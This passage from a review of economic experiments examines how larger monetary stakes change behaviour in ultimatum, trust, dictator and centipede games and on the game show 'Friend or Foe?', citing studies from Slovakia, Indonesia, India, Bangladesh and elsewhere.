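| Bangladesh, trust | Probably at least ten days' earnings | Sent a smaller share | Returned about the same share |
| Russia, wages and effort | Two to three months' salary | Paid similar wages relative to the stake | Worked as hard |
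| Bangladesh, dictator | Five months' earnings | Gave a much smaller share | Had no choice to make |

### Refusals become rarer as they become dearer

In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (1998), Slonim and Roth had Slovak students bargain over 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Each student played ten games against different anonymous opponents, always in the same role and for the same stake. Over the ten games, responders refused 26% of offers below half at the lowest stake, 16% at the middle one and 14% at the highest.

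The contrast is sharper among offers of similar size. When proposers offered between 35% and 40% of the total, responders refused 11 of 27 offers at the lowest stake, 3 of 31 at the middle one and none of 13 at the highest. At the highest stake, three responders still punished proposers by turning down offers of 40%, each giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages. Responders also refused 9 of 16 offers worth between 20% and 25% of the total.

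The first game alone does not show this pattern. Responders refused 3 of 14 unequal offers at the lowest stake, 1 of 20 at the middle one and 4 of 15 at the highest. Slonim and Roth therefore simulated 500 experiments in which higher stakes reduced refusals by as much as they had found. Their test detected the difference between the lowest and highest stakes in less than 5% of the simulations when it used only the first game, and in all of them when it used all ten games. Most proposers offer close to half, and responders seldom refuse such offers at any stake, so a one-shot experiment with a few dozen pairs contains very few informative choices. Most of the earlier experiments that found no effect of stakes on refusals were of this kind.

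Cameron's evidence from Indonesia supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Her 101 pairs of students played first for 5,000 rupiah (about $2.50) and then, with a new partner, for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. They learned the second stake only when that game began. In the second game, responders accepted 69% of offers at the lowest stake, 91% at the middle one and 90% at the highest. For an offer of a given size, they were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept at the middle stake than at the lowest, and about 17 points more likely at the highest.

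Only the 17-point difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and a joint test found no significant difference between the three stakes. An earlier draft with the same title (Cameron, 1995) reported that responders seemed as willing to refuse a given percentage at high stakes as at low ones. One student turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly what he spent in a month.

Another 40 pairs played for imaginary money and refused far more often. In the first game, they were 26 percentage points more likely to refuse a given offer than students playing for the same amount in real money. Raising the imaginary stake to 200,000 rupiah made no significant difference, as one would expect if refusals depend on how much money a player loses by refusing, since these players lost no real money at either stake.

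People seem to overstate how readily they would punish unfairness. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, a survey of the field by Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), includes an experiment in which Straub and Murnighan asked 45 people for the smallest offers they would accept. The average minimum was about 20% for sums up to $100, 17% for an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5% for an imaginary $1 million. Taken literally, the last figure means that the average respondent would turn down $100,000 because the other side would get $900,000.

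Munier and Zaharia had participants in France and Romania each play five rounds at a low stake and five at a stake 50 times as large. The larger stake was worth four months of the Romanian participants' average income. In both countries, responders were willing to accept a smaller share when more money was at stake.

### A year's wages in India

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) has the largest stakes. In eight villages in northeast India, 458 people each played one ultimatum game for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, worth 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. To get enough low offers, Andersen and colleagues explained to proposers why a responder who cared only about money would accept almost nothing. After this explanation, 88% of offers were below 30% of the total.

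Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that in the version of the game without added wealth, responders refused 46% of offers at 20 rupees, 36% at 200, 20% at 2,000 and none at 20,000. But *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that responders refused one of 24 offers at the highest stake and more than a quarter at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income. More generous offers cannot explain the fall, because proposers offered a smaller share as the stake rose.

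With only 24 offers at the highest stake, the true refusal rate there could be as high as 21%, but the decline across all four stakes is much harder to attribute to chance. Between the 20-rupee and 2,000-rupee stakes, the cost of refusing a given share rose a hundredfold, while the refusal rate fell by a little more than half. If offers had stayed the same share of the total, villagers would have given up about 40 times as much money to punish unfairness at the higher stake. The amount they were willing to give up kept growing, though more slowly than the cost of refusing, until the stake approached a year's income. At that level, refusing 20% of the total meant giving up 320 hours' wages, or eight full working weeks.

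The 2015 summary points out an ethical problem with the design. Encouraging poor villagers to make unfair offers made them more likely to end up with nothing, when a fairer offer might have earned them weeks of income.

### Why most proposers kept offering nearly half

If responders become easier to satisfy, a selfish proposer should offer less. Most proposers outside India did not, at least at first. In the opening game in Slovakia, average offers were 45% of the total at the lowest stake, 46% at the middle one and 42% at the highest, differences that could easily be due to chance. In the second game in Indonesia, the averages were 40%, 45% and 42%. Among the 37 Indonesian proposers whose stake jumped to 200,000 rupiah, the number offering less than a fifth fell from nine to three. Munier and Zaharia's proposers also offered more when the stake was larger.

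Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 studies that varied the stake, with 3,233 participants in all. They measured the effect as d, the difference between average offers at low and high stakes divided by the standard deviation of offers. For ultimatum games d was 0.02, which is less than half a percentage point of the total if offers vary as much as Cameron's did. Larger gaps between the stakes made little difference to d. The pooled estimate covers only offers, so it is not evidence for or against the fall in refusals.

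An earlier meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan summarise, covered 75 experiments and found that both offers and refusals fell as stakes rose. Its result for refusals agrees with the experiments in Slovakia and India. For offers, the estimate by Larney and colleagues is probably more reliable, because they included only studies that varied the stake, and excluded those that used imaginary money or money participants had earned.

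Cameron suggests that proposers offer so much at high stakes because they have more to lose from a refusal. Someone who becomes more cautious as the sums grow may keep offering half even if she expects responders to accept less. Proposers also have a reason besides caution to make fair offers, because responders refuse low offers more often, even at the highest stake. From the Slovak data, Slonim and Roth estimate that responders would refuse 25% of the money about 78% of the time at the lowest stake and 33% at the highest. For an offer of 45%, the figures are 9% and 1.5%.

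A proposer who offers 25% therefore earns, on average, 17% of the total at the lowest stake and 50% at the highest. One who offers 45% earns 50% at the lowest stake and 54% at the highest. Raising the stake removed most of the penalty for a low offer, but a selfish proposer indifferent to risk would still have done slightly better by offering 45%.

Offers at high stakes can also change with experience. Among Slovak proposers whose first offer was at least 35%, offers fell over the ten games at both higher stakes but stayed level at the lowest. Slonim and Roth think proposers learned that they could offer less because refusals were rarer at higher stakes. Offers that hold steady as stakes rise in a one-shot game may therefore reflect a familiar norm, but they don't show whether people would keep following it with experience.

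Karagözoğlu and Urhan conclude that experiments on bargaining and distribution do not show clearly how stakes affect behavior. One of their explanations is that as the stake rises, fair offers cost proposers more, but proposers also become more afraid of losing the money, so the two effects may cancel out. This explains the mixed results for offers well, but it applies much less to refusals, because a responder who has seen an offer knows exactly how much she would lose by refusing it. Most of the experiments with very large stakes found that responders refuse less often when refusing costs them more.

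### Threats to retaliate

A threat to punish a defector works only if carrying it out is likely enough to make defection a bad bet. In the ultimatum game, suppose that a responder accepts an offer of s with probability a and always accepts an equal split. A proposer who cares only about her average earnings makes the lower offer if

(1 − s) × a > 1/2

With an offer of 25%, this holds once the chance of acceptance is above two-thirds. The refusal rates from India show roughly where the threat stops working:

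| Total at stake (rupees) | Hours' wages | Offers refused | Average return to a proposer who offers 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 46% | 40% of the total |
| 200 | 16 | 36% | 48% |
| 2,000 | 160 | 20% | 60% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 0% | 75% |

An equal split brings the proposer 50%, so offering 25% was a slightly worse bet at 200 rupees and a clearly better one at 2,000. The last column assumes that responders refused offers of 25% as often as they refused the average offer. Many offers were below 25%, so responders probably refused offers of 25% less often than the column assumes, and the lower offer may have become the better bet at a stake below 2,000 rupees.

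Deterrence can therefore fail well before people stop punishing. At 2,000 rupees, responders still rejected one offer in five, even though rejecting a typical unfair offer cost them several days' wages. Yet a proposer could earn more by making a low offer despite the risk of rejection. Someone tempted to defect at high stakes only has to believe that retaliation has become too rare to outweigh the gain.

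This applies to retaliation that leaves the retaliator worse off, such as boycotting profitable trade or cutting prices below cost. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the usual response to defection is to stop cooperating, which is in the retaliator's interest if she expects the other player to keep defecting. The ultimatum experiments give no reason to think that the threat to stop cooperating becomes less credible as the stakes rise.

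High stakes may make a threat of permanent defection harder to sustain. A player who responds to one defection by never cooperating again also gives up her own gains from future cooperation. When those gains are large, both sides have a reason to settle and resume cooperating, and a defector who foresees this has less to fear.

### Trust and its return

Returning money in a trust game is closer to conditional cooperation than refusing an offer is. In *Does Stake Size Matter in Trust Games*, Johansson-Stenman, Martinsson and Mahmud (2005) gave each sender in rural Bangladesh 40, 200 or 1,000 taka, using three groups of about 60 people. In a dictator experiment published ten years later, 100 taka was about a day's earnings there, so 1,000 taka was probably at least ten days' earnings at the time of the trust game.

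In Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson's trust game, senders passed on a smaller share as the stake rose. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that receivers returned about the same share at every stake. Even at the highest stake, most senders and receivers sent substantial fractions, and according to the 2004 draft of the study, few senders kept everything.

Senders may have become more cautious, since losing 1,000 taka hurts more than losing 40, or they may have wrongly expected receivers to return less. The amount sent does not show which explanation is right, because it does not measure trust alone. A later paper, *Trust, trust games and stated trust* (Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, 2013), found that the amount sent depended on need as well as on trust and expectations.

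Second movers in Tokyo, by contrast, returned cooperation less often at higher stakes. But they could compare several stakes, whereas each group in Bangladesh had only one, so the Bangladesh result is weaker evidence about how someone who has repaid small favours would act if they suddenly had to repay a very large one.

Ernst Fehr, Urs Fischbacher and Elena Tougareva used a gift-exchange game, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, to study reciprocation at higher stakes in Moscow. Participants acting as employers offer a wage, and those acting as workers then choose how much effort to make. Effort is costly to the worker and the contract cannot enforce it, so a selfish worker does the minimum whatever the wage. The high stake was worth roughly two to three months' salary, ten times the low one.

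At both stakes, employers offered about three times the wage a competitive market would have produced. Once workers had the offer, they could have kept the gain without repaying it, but they put in about as much effort when the stakes were ten times as large. The participants played ten times, so the result is not just a first reaction to an unfamiliar game. Of all the experiments with months of income at stake, this one is the most encouraging for conditional cooperation.

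Most of the evidence from richer countries involves sums too small to add much. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a German study by Naef and Schupp in which senders passed on 52% of €10 and 50% of €100, and receivers were equally trustworthy at both stakes. But in a French study by Centorrino and colleagues, fewer receivers returned anything when the stake rose from €4 to €8. A meta-analysis of 162 trust games by Johnson and Mislin found no effect of the stake, but only eight of those games involved more than $25.

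### Giving when the other side cannot refuse

In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse the offer, and people give a smaller share when the stakes are larger. Larney and colleagues estimate a small effect (d = 0.14), equivalent to giving 3.5 percentage points less of the total if the standard deviation of gifts is 25 points. Unlike in the ultimatum game, the effect was considerably larger in studies with a wider gap between the low and high stakes. In ultimatum games, fear of refusal probably keeps offers from falling as much as generosity does.

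Results from individual studies vary. Hopp found no effect of the stake in a large online dictator game. In an experiment that Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, Bellemare and colleagues had 142 Danish participants in the dictator's role make the same choice at three stakes. They could give up 4 kroner to spare another person a loss of 26, 8 to spare a loss of 52, or 16 to spare a loss of 104. About 100 responded to the stake, and most of these became more selfish as it rose. If guilt had grown in proportion to the sums, their choices would not have changed. Each person could compare all three stakes, as in Tokyo, and differences of a dollar or two were enough to change behaviour.

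The largest gifts in the survey come from another experiment in rural Bangladesh, by Leibbrandt and colleagues. The total was either 100 taka or 10,000 taka, and the larger sum equalled about five months' earnings. Dictators who started with the money gave 25% of the smaller sum but only 3.7% of the larger. Their gifts rose from 25 taka to about 370, while the total rose a hundredfold.

Leibbrandt and colleagues also had some dictators decide how much to take from a recipient who already held the money. These dictators left about the same share at both stakes. The combined figures for all dictators imply a share of roughly 30%, if the groups were equal in size. Taking money and declining to give it can lead to the same final division, but people treated the two choices very differently when five months' earnings were at stake.

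This distinction matters for social dilemmas because defecting against a cooperator can feel like taking from someone else or like keeping what is one's own. A fishing crew that exceeds its quota takes fish from the other crews, while a member of a public goods group who contributes nothing just keeps her own money. If the result from Bangladesh holds more widely, people should be more likely to show restraint at high stakes when they think what they could gain by defecting already belongs to someone else. However, one experiment on giving is weak evidence for such a general claim, and nobody in it could lose money because another player defected.

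### Poor countries and different cultures

One objection to all this evidence is that the people who played for the largest stakes were poor and lived in societies with their own norms of fairness. People from different cultures can play these games very differently. Henrich and Henrich found in *Fairness Without Punishment* that villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa were much less willing to punish than American students, and that most of the villagers accepted offers of zero. If Indian villagers bargaining over a year's income behaved differently from American students bargaining over $10, the difference could come from culture, poverty or the stake.

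The experiments avoid this problem by comparing different stakes within the same country. Local norms and incomes cannot explain why refusals in the Indian villages were common at 20 rupees and almost absent at 20,000. The comparison is most reliable when people are assigned to stakes at random. Slonim and Roth used a single stake in each session, as did Cameron, so the groups playing for different stakes may have differed in other ways.

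The three groups in Cameron's experiment made somewhat different offers even at the same stake. In the first game, when all three played for 5,000 rupiah, average offers were 47%, 43% and 38%, a wider spread than in the second game, when the groups played for different stakes. To account for this, Cameron also looked at how each person's offer changed between the games, and still found no significant effect of the stake.

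At higher stakes, refusals fell or responders accepted smaller shares in Slovakia, France, Romania and India, and probably in Indonesia. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report the same for a survey experiment with about 800 randomly selected adults in Taiwan, where the higher stake was worth ten hours' wages. A pattern found in so many places is unlikely to be peculiar to one culture. Culture could still influence how strongly people respond to a higher stake, and the stake at which punishment disappears may well vary.

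Poverty is harder to discount, because a month's income may buy a poor family things it cannot do without, whereas a wealthy person or company may be able to give up the equivalent with less hardship. Karagözoğlu and Urhan cite the economist Richard Thaler's prediction that the smallest offer a person would accept rises with her wealth. If he was right, richer people would keep refusing unfair offers at stakes as large, relative to their income, as those at which the Indian villagers had almost stopped refusing. The results from the Cape Town schools are a reason to doubt this, since pupils from the poorest communities spent the most on punishing each other.

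## Games in which the stakes grow from move to move

In the bargaining and trust experiments, participants faced one stake at a time, usually with a stranger. Business partners often start with a small order and move on to a large one later, when each knows how the other behaved with less to gain. Economists study this with two games. In one, players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot of money grow. In the other, the same pair plays a prisoner's dilemma twice, for different sums.

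### How the centipede game works

In the centipede game, each player in turn either stops and takes the larger share of the pot, or passes and lets it grow. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used a version with six moves in which every pass doubles the pot:

| Move | Who chooses | Player 1 gets if the game stops here | Player 2 gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | $4 | $1 |
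| 2 | Player 2 | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Player 1 | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Player 2 | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | Player 1 | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Player 2 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At the sixth move, Player 2 gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so a selfish player stops. Player 1 can foresee this at the fifth move, so she stops and takes $64 rather than pass and receive $32. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies at every earlier move. If both players are selfish and each knows that the other reasons this way, Player 1 stops at the first move. She gets $4 and Player 2 gets $1, although each would have received at least $64 if nobody had stopped.

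However, a player needs very little optimism to pass. Suppose Player 1 passes at the first move and plans to stop at the third. She gets $16 if Player 2 passes and $2 if he stops, compared with a certain $4 for stopping now. Passing gives her more on average if the chance that he passes is above one in seven. This threshold is the same at each of the first four moves, because the payoffs grow in proportion.

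McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, explained the passing they observed by arguing that even selfish players have a reason to pass early on if they think there is a small chance that their partner is an altruist. In their account, selfish players become more likely to stop as the pot grows. Healy (2024) asked players about their preferences and beliefs, and found that selfish players passed at early moves because they correctly expected altruistic partners to pass back.

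According to Caltech, where McKelvey and Palfrey ran their experiment, only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity. Most subjects passed on their first move, and the probability of taking the money rose with every turn. That rise is weak evidence about the effect of higher stakes, because each turn also brings the end of the game closer. Playing the whole game for larger sums is a better test.

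### Centipede games with high payoffs

McKelvey and Palfrey included a version of the centipede game with higher payoffs. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that the first player stopped immediately in 15% of those games, compared with 7% of the ordinary four-move games and 1% of the six-move games. The difference suggests that higher stakes discourage cooperation, but the first player still passed in 85% of the high-payoff games.

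Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the original design over ten rounds and then changed it step by step. Players stopped earlier when the stakes were higher, and also when the player who had not taken the money got nothing. Because each change was small, this result is better evidence for an effect of the stakes than a comparison between unrelated experiments would be.

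The effect was much stronger in a three-player, nine-move game with unusually high stakes, which Rapoport, Stein and colleagues (2003) studied over 60 rounds in *Equilibrium play and adaptive learning in a three-person centipede game*. If nobody stopped, all three players got nothing. In *Competitive Centipede Games*, Krockow, Pulford and Colman (2015) report that almost 40% of the games ended at the first move and that players cooperated less and less as the rounds went on.

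Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002), in *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust*, compared high-stakes play in these games with play for smaller sums. Players at high stakes had come close to stopping immediately, but at lower stakes they found "dramatically different patterns of behavior". They concluded that the size of the incentive can matter considerably when cooperation depends on mutual trust. The high-stakes and low-stakes players took part in separate studies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

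Levitt and colleagues found no such breakdown when 103 pairs of chess players played the game in the table once. The first player could end up with $256. Very few first players stopped at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did.

| Experiment | Players and moves | Rounds and stakes | Games that ended at the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | Two players, four moves | Ordinary payoffs | 7% |
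| McKelvey and Palfrey | Two players, six moves | Ordinary payoffs | 1% |
| McKelvey and Palfrey | Two players | Higher payoffs | 15% |
| Levitt and colleagues | Two players, six moves | One round, up to $256 | 3.9% |
| *Competitive Centipede Games* | Two players, eight moves | 20 rounds, very low stakes | 2.2% |
| Rapoport and colleagues | Three players, nine moves | 60 rounds, unusually high stakes | Almost 40% |

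In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of their chess players, including every grandmaster, stopped immediately. Levitt and colleagues used similar players and a similar game, so it is unclear why the results differ so much. Levitt and colleagues also had their players take turns adding numbers from 1 to 9 until one of them reached exactly 100, a game that a player can win by working backwards from the end. Nobody who played it perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game, so an inability to reason backwards does not explain the passing that Levitt and colleagues saw.

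Beliefs about the partner probably matter more than the size of the stake. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiments, chess players stopped at the first move less often when they faced students than when they faced each other. A player who thinks her partner will stop at the next move has to stop now, whatever the stake.

### Why stakes mattered here but not in most one-shot games

The three-player results seem to contradict the one-shot experiments, where the size of a single stake usually made little difference. The sums were larger in the three-player game, but players also had 60 rounds to learn, and the penalty for passing was harsher.

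Large sums alone do not seem to stop people from cooperating. Levitt and colleagues' chess players could win hundreds of dollars and still passed. But the first mover risked only $2 by passing, since she would get $2 instead of $4 if her partner stopped next, and the large sums were several moves away. Her first choice is therefore a weak test of whether people cooperate when they have a lot to lose.

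Learning is a more promising explanation. Murphy, Rapoport and Parco (2006), in *The breakdown of cooperation in iterative real-time trust dilemmas*, had groups play a similar game in continuous time. Everyone's payoff grew until one player stopped the clock, and the others received only a fraction of what that player got. Cooperation broke down over repeated games in every version, and faster in larger groups. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that experienced players in prisoner's dilemmas with a known number of rounds come to cooperate conditionally up to a certain round and then defect.

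But repetition alone doesn't always have this effect. The 82 students in *Competitive Centipede Games* each played 20 rounds, with no clear trend towards more or less cooperation. They had almost nothing to gain by learning, because the experimenters paid only one person per session, for one randomly chosen game. That payment averaged £5.60, or about 27 pence per participant. If people learn faster when their mistakes cost more, repetition should erode cooperation mainly at high stakes. The Slovak proposers, who learned to offer less only at the higher stakes, fit this pattern.

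The third possible explanation is that stopping was more attractive in the three-player game because of how its payoffs were arranged. *Competitive Centipede Games* tested two of the features that discourage passing:

| Version of the game | Average move at which it ended |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.13 |
| The player who did not stop the game gets nothing | 5.74 |
| Both features | 5.12 |
| Everyone gets nothing if nobody stops | 4.29 |

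Paying nothing at the end made players stop almost two moves earlier, but they still rarely stopped at the first move. Having three players probably also discourages passing, because a player who passes gets another turn only if both of the others pass too. If each of them passes 70% of the time, she gets that turn 49% of the time, compared with 70% in a two-player game.

These features help explain why the three-player game produced so much early stopping, but they cannot explain why play changed when the stakes fell, because Rapoport and colleagues and Parco and colleagues used the same game. Most plausibly, the size of the stake and the opportunity to learn reinforced each other in a game where passing was already risky. If so, the one-shot results describe how people first react to a large sum, and they may overestimate how much people will cooperate once they have experience. Having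 people play the three-player game only once, at both the high and the low stakes, would show how much of the difference depends on learning.

Rapoport and colleagues drew their groups from a fairly small pool, so players must often have met the same partners again. Some may have been responding to earlier encounters rather than treating each game as new.

Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed the centipede experiments and found that people cooperate frequently except under certain extreme conditions. The strongest influences they listed included the gain from cooperating, the risk of passing, the number of players and repetition, but not the absolute size of the stake. Cooperation also depended on whether individuals or groups made the decisions, which matters when applying these results to companies.

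### Starting small

Players in the centipede game cannot choose how quickly the stakes grow. In a 2006 experiment, James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson tested whether some ways of dividing a fixed total stake between two rounds produce more cooperation than others. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (2018), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson describe that experiment and repeat it with players who choose the division themselves.

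In each round, a player either keeps x tokens or gives her partner 3x. If both give, each gets 3x, and if both keep, each gets x. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets 4x. The values of x in the two rounds, x₁ and x₂, always add up to 10. A token was worth 6 cents, so nobody could earn more than $2.40 from one pair of rounds.

Andreoni and colleagues assume that in a single game some people always cooperate, some never do, and others cooperate only if they are confident enough that their partner will too. They also assume that the confidence required differs from person to person. In the first round, players can learn something about each other before they play the second.

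Selfish players complicate this, because they may cooperate in the first round to look trustworthy. A selfish player gives up exactly x₁ by doing so, whatever her partner does. If her partner cooperates in the second round, she gains 3x₂. Let r be the amount by which her early cooperation raises the chance of that. Pretending to be cooperative pays if

3 × r × x₂ > x₁

With equal stakes, r has to be more than one third. When the stakes are larger in the second round, pretending costs less and can earn more, so r can be lower. The last column of the table shows the effect on earnings in the experiment where a computer set the stakes at random, based on the curve that Andreoni and colleagues fitted to the results.

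| Share of the stakes in round two | Smallest r that makes pretending worthwhile | Estimated joint earnings compared with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | – |
| 64% | 19% | +0.7 tokens |
| 80% | 8% | −0.7 tokens |
| 90% | 4% | −3.1 tokens |
| 100% | 0% | −7.0 tokens |

Moving some of the money from the first round to the second helps up to a point. More people cooperate in the first round because doing so is less risky, and pairs who have cooperated once can do so again for more money. But as the stakes in the second round grow, more of the selfish players pretend to be cooperative in the first, and they have more to gain by defecting in the second.

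Suppose that half of all players are conditional cooperators and the other half are selfish. If two in five selfish players pretend to be conditional cooperators, someone who cooperated in the first round has a 71% chance of being a real one. If all of them pretend, the chance is 50%, the same as before the first round. In *Starting Small*, an earlier version of the paper, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) describe first-round choices in such a game as "cheap talk" because they cost too little to convey information.

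Starting small had only a slight advantage. On the fitted curve, the best division earned a pair 0.7 tokens, or about 4 cents, more than equal stakes. Putting 90% of the money in the second round cost them more than four times that amount. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving nearly all the money to the last round than for any particular way of starting small.

### Letting the players choose

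In the later experiment, each player proposed a stake for the first round, and the computer picked one without revealing whose it was. In the main sessions, 44 students each played 20 games with different partners. As with random stakes, average earnings were highest when 60% of the money was in the second round.

The students did not see this immediately. In the first six games, 61% of them put more of the money in the first round on average, and 36% put more in the second. In the last six games, 54% put more in the second round and 36% put more in the first. Another 22 students played 40 games, and the share putting more in the second round rose from 45% to 64%. The average student still left slightly less for the second round than the most profitable division required.

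In the last ten games, pairs whose members chose the stakes earned about 10% more than pairs with random stakes, partly because they avoided the worst divisions. But even with a balanced division, in which 40% to 60% of the money was in the second round, pairs earned about 19% more if a player had chosen it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that choosing a balanced division signals a willingness to cooperate. In the later games, students were more likely to cooperate in the first round when they could tell that their partner had also proposed a balanced division, although this result was only marginally significant. People who like balanced divisions may also simply be more cooperative.

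These improvements started from a low level. A pair earned 60 tokens if both cooperated throughout and 20 if both always defected. With random stakes, average joint earnings fell from about 32 tokens in the first ten games to 24 in the last ten. Pairs who chose their own stakes earned about 27 in the last ten, roughly a sixth of the way from constant defection to full cooperation. Experience reduced cooperation here too, though very little money was at stake.

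### When the last dilemma is much larger than the others

The two-round experiments test how the stakes should be divided between the rounds, while the centipede experiments also test what happens when all the sums are large. In both, a selfish person may cooperate early in the hope of profiting later. Partners who know that their last dilemma will be far larger than any before it should therefore expect cooperation in the earlier ones, but treat it as weak evidence of how the other will act in the last one.

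In Andreoni and Samuelson's game, if the last round is 100 times as large as the one before, a selfish player can expect to gain by cooperating in the smaller round whenever this raises the chance that her partner cooperates in the last round by more than 1/300. Almost any selfish player who thought that her cooperation had some effect on her partner would therefore cooperate in the smaller round. She would then defect in the last round, because she would have no later cooperation to protect.

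This assumes that the players see the large dilemma coming. If it surprises them, they can't have cooperated earlier in order to exploit it, so their record is better evidence that they are really willing to cooperate. Even then, the record shows what they did when cooperating cost them little, and the Tokyo residents who cooperated for 300 yen often refused to do so for 1,500. *Cooperation and Trust in Japanese and British Samples* suggests that when players don't know the later payoffs, those who expect lower stakes cooperate more.

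Raising the stakes gradually can help sustain cooperation if the relationship has no known end. Suppose a player has a discount factor of 0.6, but each round is 50% larger than the last. The next round is then worth 0.9 times as much to her as the present one (0.6 × 1.5), so she has much more reason to protect the relationship than if the stakes were constant. The benefit disappears when the stakes stop growing or the players reach the last round. In the centipede game, the pot doubles at each move, but players still become more likely to stop as it grows.

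Partners who can divide the last dilemma into smaller ones should therefore do so, without leaving most of the value to the last one. If they can't, a partner's earlier cooperation should reassure them very little. Earlier defection would be more informative, because even a selfish partner had a strong reason to avoid it.

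## Friend or Foe: two seasons of an American game show

On the American game show *Friend or Foe?*, two strangers who had just won money together each decided, simultaneously and only once, whether to share it. They would not play together again. In *Friend or Foe? A Natural Experiment of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist John List (2006) estimated that running 117 such games in a laboratory would cost well over $350,000. The Game Show Network, a cable channel, first broadcast the show in June 2002. The producers taped 40 episodes before the show aired and another 65 afterwards, so researchers can compare contestants who knew nothing about how others had played with contestants who could have watched them.

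### How contestants earned and divided the pot

Each episode began with six strangers. A producer described everyone's good and bad points, and three of the six then chose partners from the other three. The teams played three rounds of trivia, with four questions worth $500 each, then four worth $1,000 each, and finally up to ten worth $500 each. Ten correct answers in the last round doubled the team's whole total. The lowest-scoring team left after each of the first two rounds, and the last team left after the third. Before leaving, the two partners entered a "Trust Box", where each chose "foe" by pressing a button that nobody else could see, or "friend" by leaving it alone.

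If the pot held x dollars, the payoffs were as follows, with yours first:

| | Other plays friend | Other plays foe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play friend** | x/2, x/2 | 0, x |
| **You play foe** | x, 0 | 0, 0 |

These are the sums of money to which the guilt model adds guilt and dismay.

Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues gathered the choices of all 630 contestants in the 315 games. The pots averaged $3,314 and ranged from $200, which a team received even with no correct answers, to $16,400. Of the contestants, 55% chose foe.

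### Large pots and small ones

Contestants chose foe 55% of the time when the pot was below $3,000, 54% when it was above $3,000 and 55% when it was above $5,000. (The tables show that these figures are for foe, although the introductions to both working papers present them as the share who chose friend.) The regressions in the 2003 version imply that a pot ten times as large changed the share choosing foe by about 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. This is consistent with a modest decline in cooperation at higher stakes, but not with a collapse.

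List reached the same conclusion from 117 games in the first season, in which half the contestants chose friend. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues used the same games, and List checked the data against Waldfogel's, so his study confirms their analysis without adding any contestants. David Kalist has published the choices of 454 contestants in *Data from the Television Game Show "Friend or Foe?"*, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

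The one exception was the smallest pot, $200, where only 39% of the 36 contestants chose foe. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be because these pairs had not answered a single question correctly, so neither partner had earned anything that the other could take.

The show did not assign pots at random, which is a bigger problem. Pairs who played for more had usually answered more questions together and had watched other teams leave. If working together makes people more reluctant to betray each other, that reluctance would have grown with the pot and could have hidden an effect of the money. The 200 contestants who left after the first round are easier to compare because they had all worked through the same number of questions. Among them, a tenfold increase in the pot was associated with choosing foe about 11 percentage points more often, but the margin of error is about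 23 points and the $200 pots probably account for much of the increase. The flat rate is therefore a reliable description of the show, but weaker evidence that money has no effect on people whose relationship stays the same.

### Why so many contestants shared

List compares the 50% of contestants who cooperated in the first season with about 33% of players in one-shot laboratory prisoner's dilemmas. Several differences from a laboratory may have encouraged sharing on the show. The host told contestants that they would "work together to build a trust fund", and the choices were called friend and foe, not A and B.

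Partners had also earned the pot together. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) suggests that this made contestants more willing to share than those on a similar Dutch show, who earned their money separately. Someone who chose foe was trying to take money her partner had helped to win. In rural Bangladesh, too, people with five months' earnings at stake were much more reluctant to take another person's money than to keep their own.

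But earning the money could also make contestants feel entitled to it. In the first season, the partner who had given more correct answers was more likely to choose foe, by about 5 percentage points for each additional answer. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues interpret this as reciprocity, with the partner who had contributed less repaying a kind of gift. They found no sign that the effect depended on the size of the pot, and the effect disappeared in the second season.

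Sharing also varied with how partners were chosen. When at least two of the three contestants who were choosing picked the same person, that person could choose among them. List estimates that the resulting pairs were 23 percentage points more likely to share than pairs who had not chosen each other in the first round of selection. Being chosen may have created some loyalty, or people may have been good at spotting a trustworthy partner. Either way, these contestants had more reason to trust each other than strangers matched at random by an experimenter.

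### What the second season's contestants could have seen

The channel showed the first 40 episodes twice every weekday from 3 June 2002 and repeated them at weekends. The producers taped the second season's 65 episodes late that summer, so its contestants could have watched 240 people make the same choice before they faced it themselves. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues had no record of which contestants had watched, but people who apply to appear on a show have probably seen it.

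In the first season, contestants' choices varied with their own traits but not with their opponents'. Of those aged 27 or under, 65% chose foe, compared with 39% of older contestants. The rates were 53% for men and 46% for women, and 58% for black contestants and 48% for white ones.

In the second season, the overall foe rate rose from 49% to 58%. Members of the groups that had cooperated more now treated opponents differently depending on which group they belonged to:

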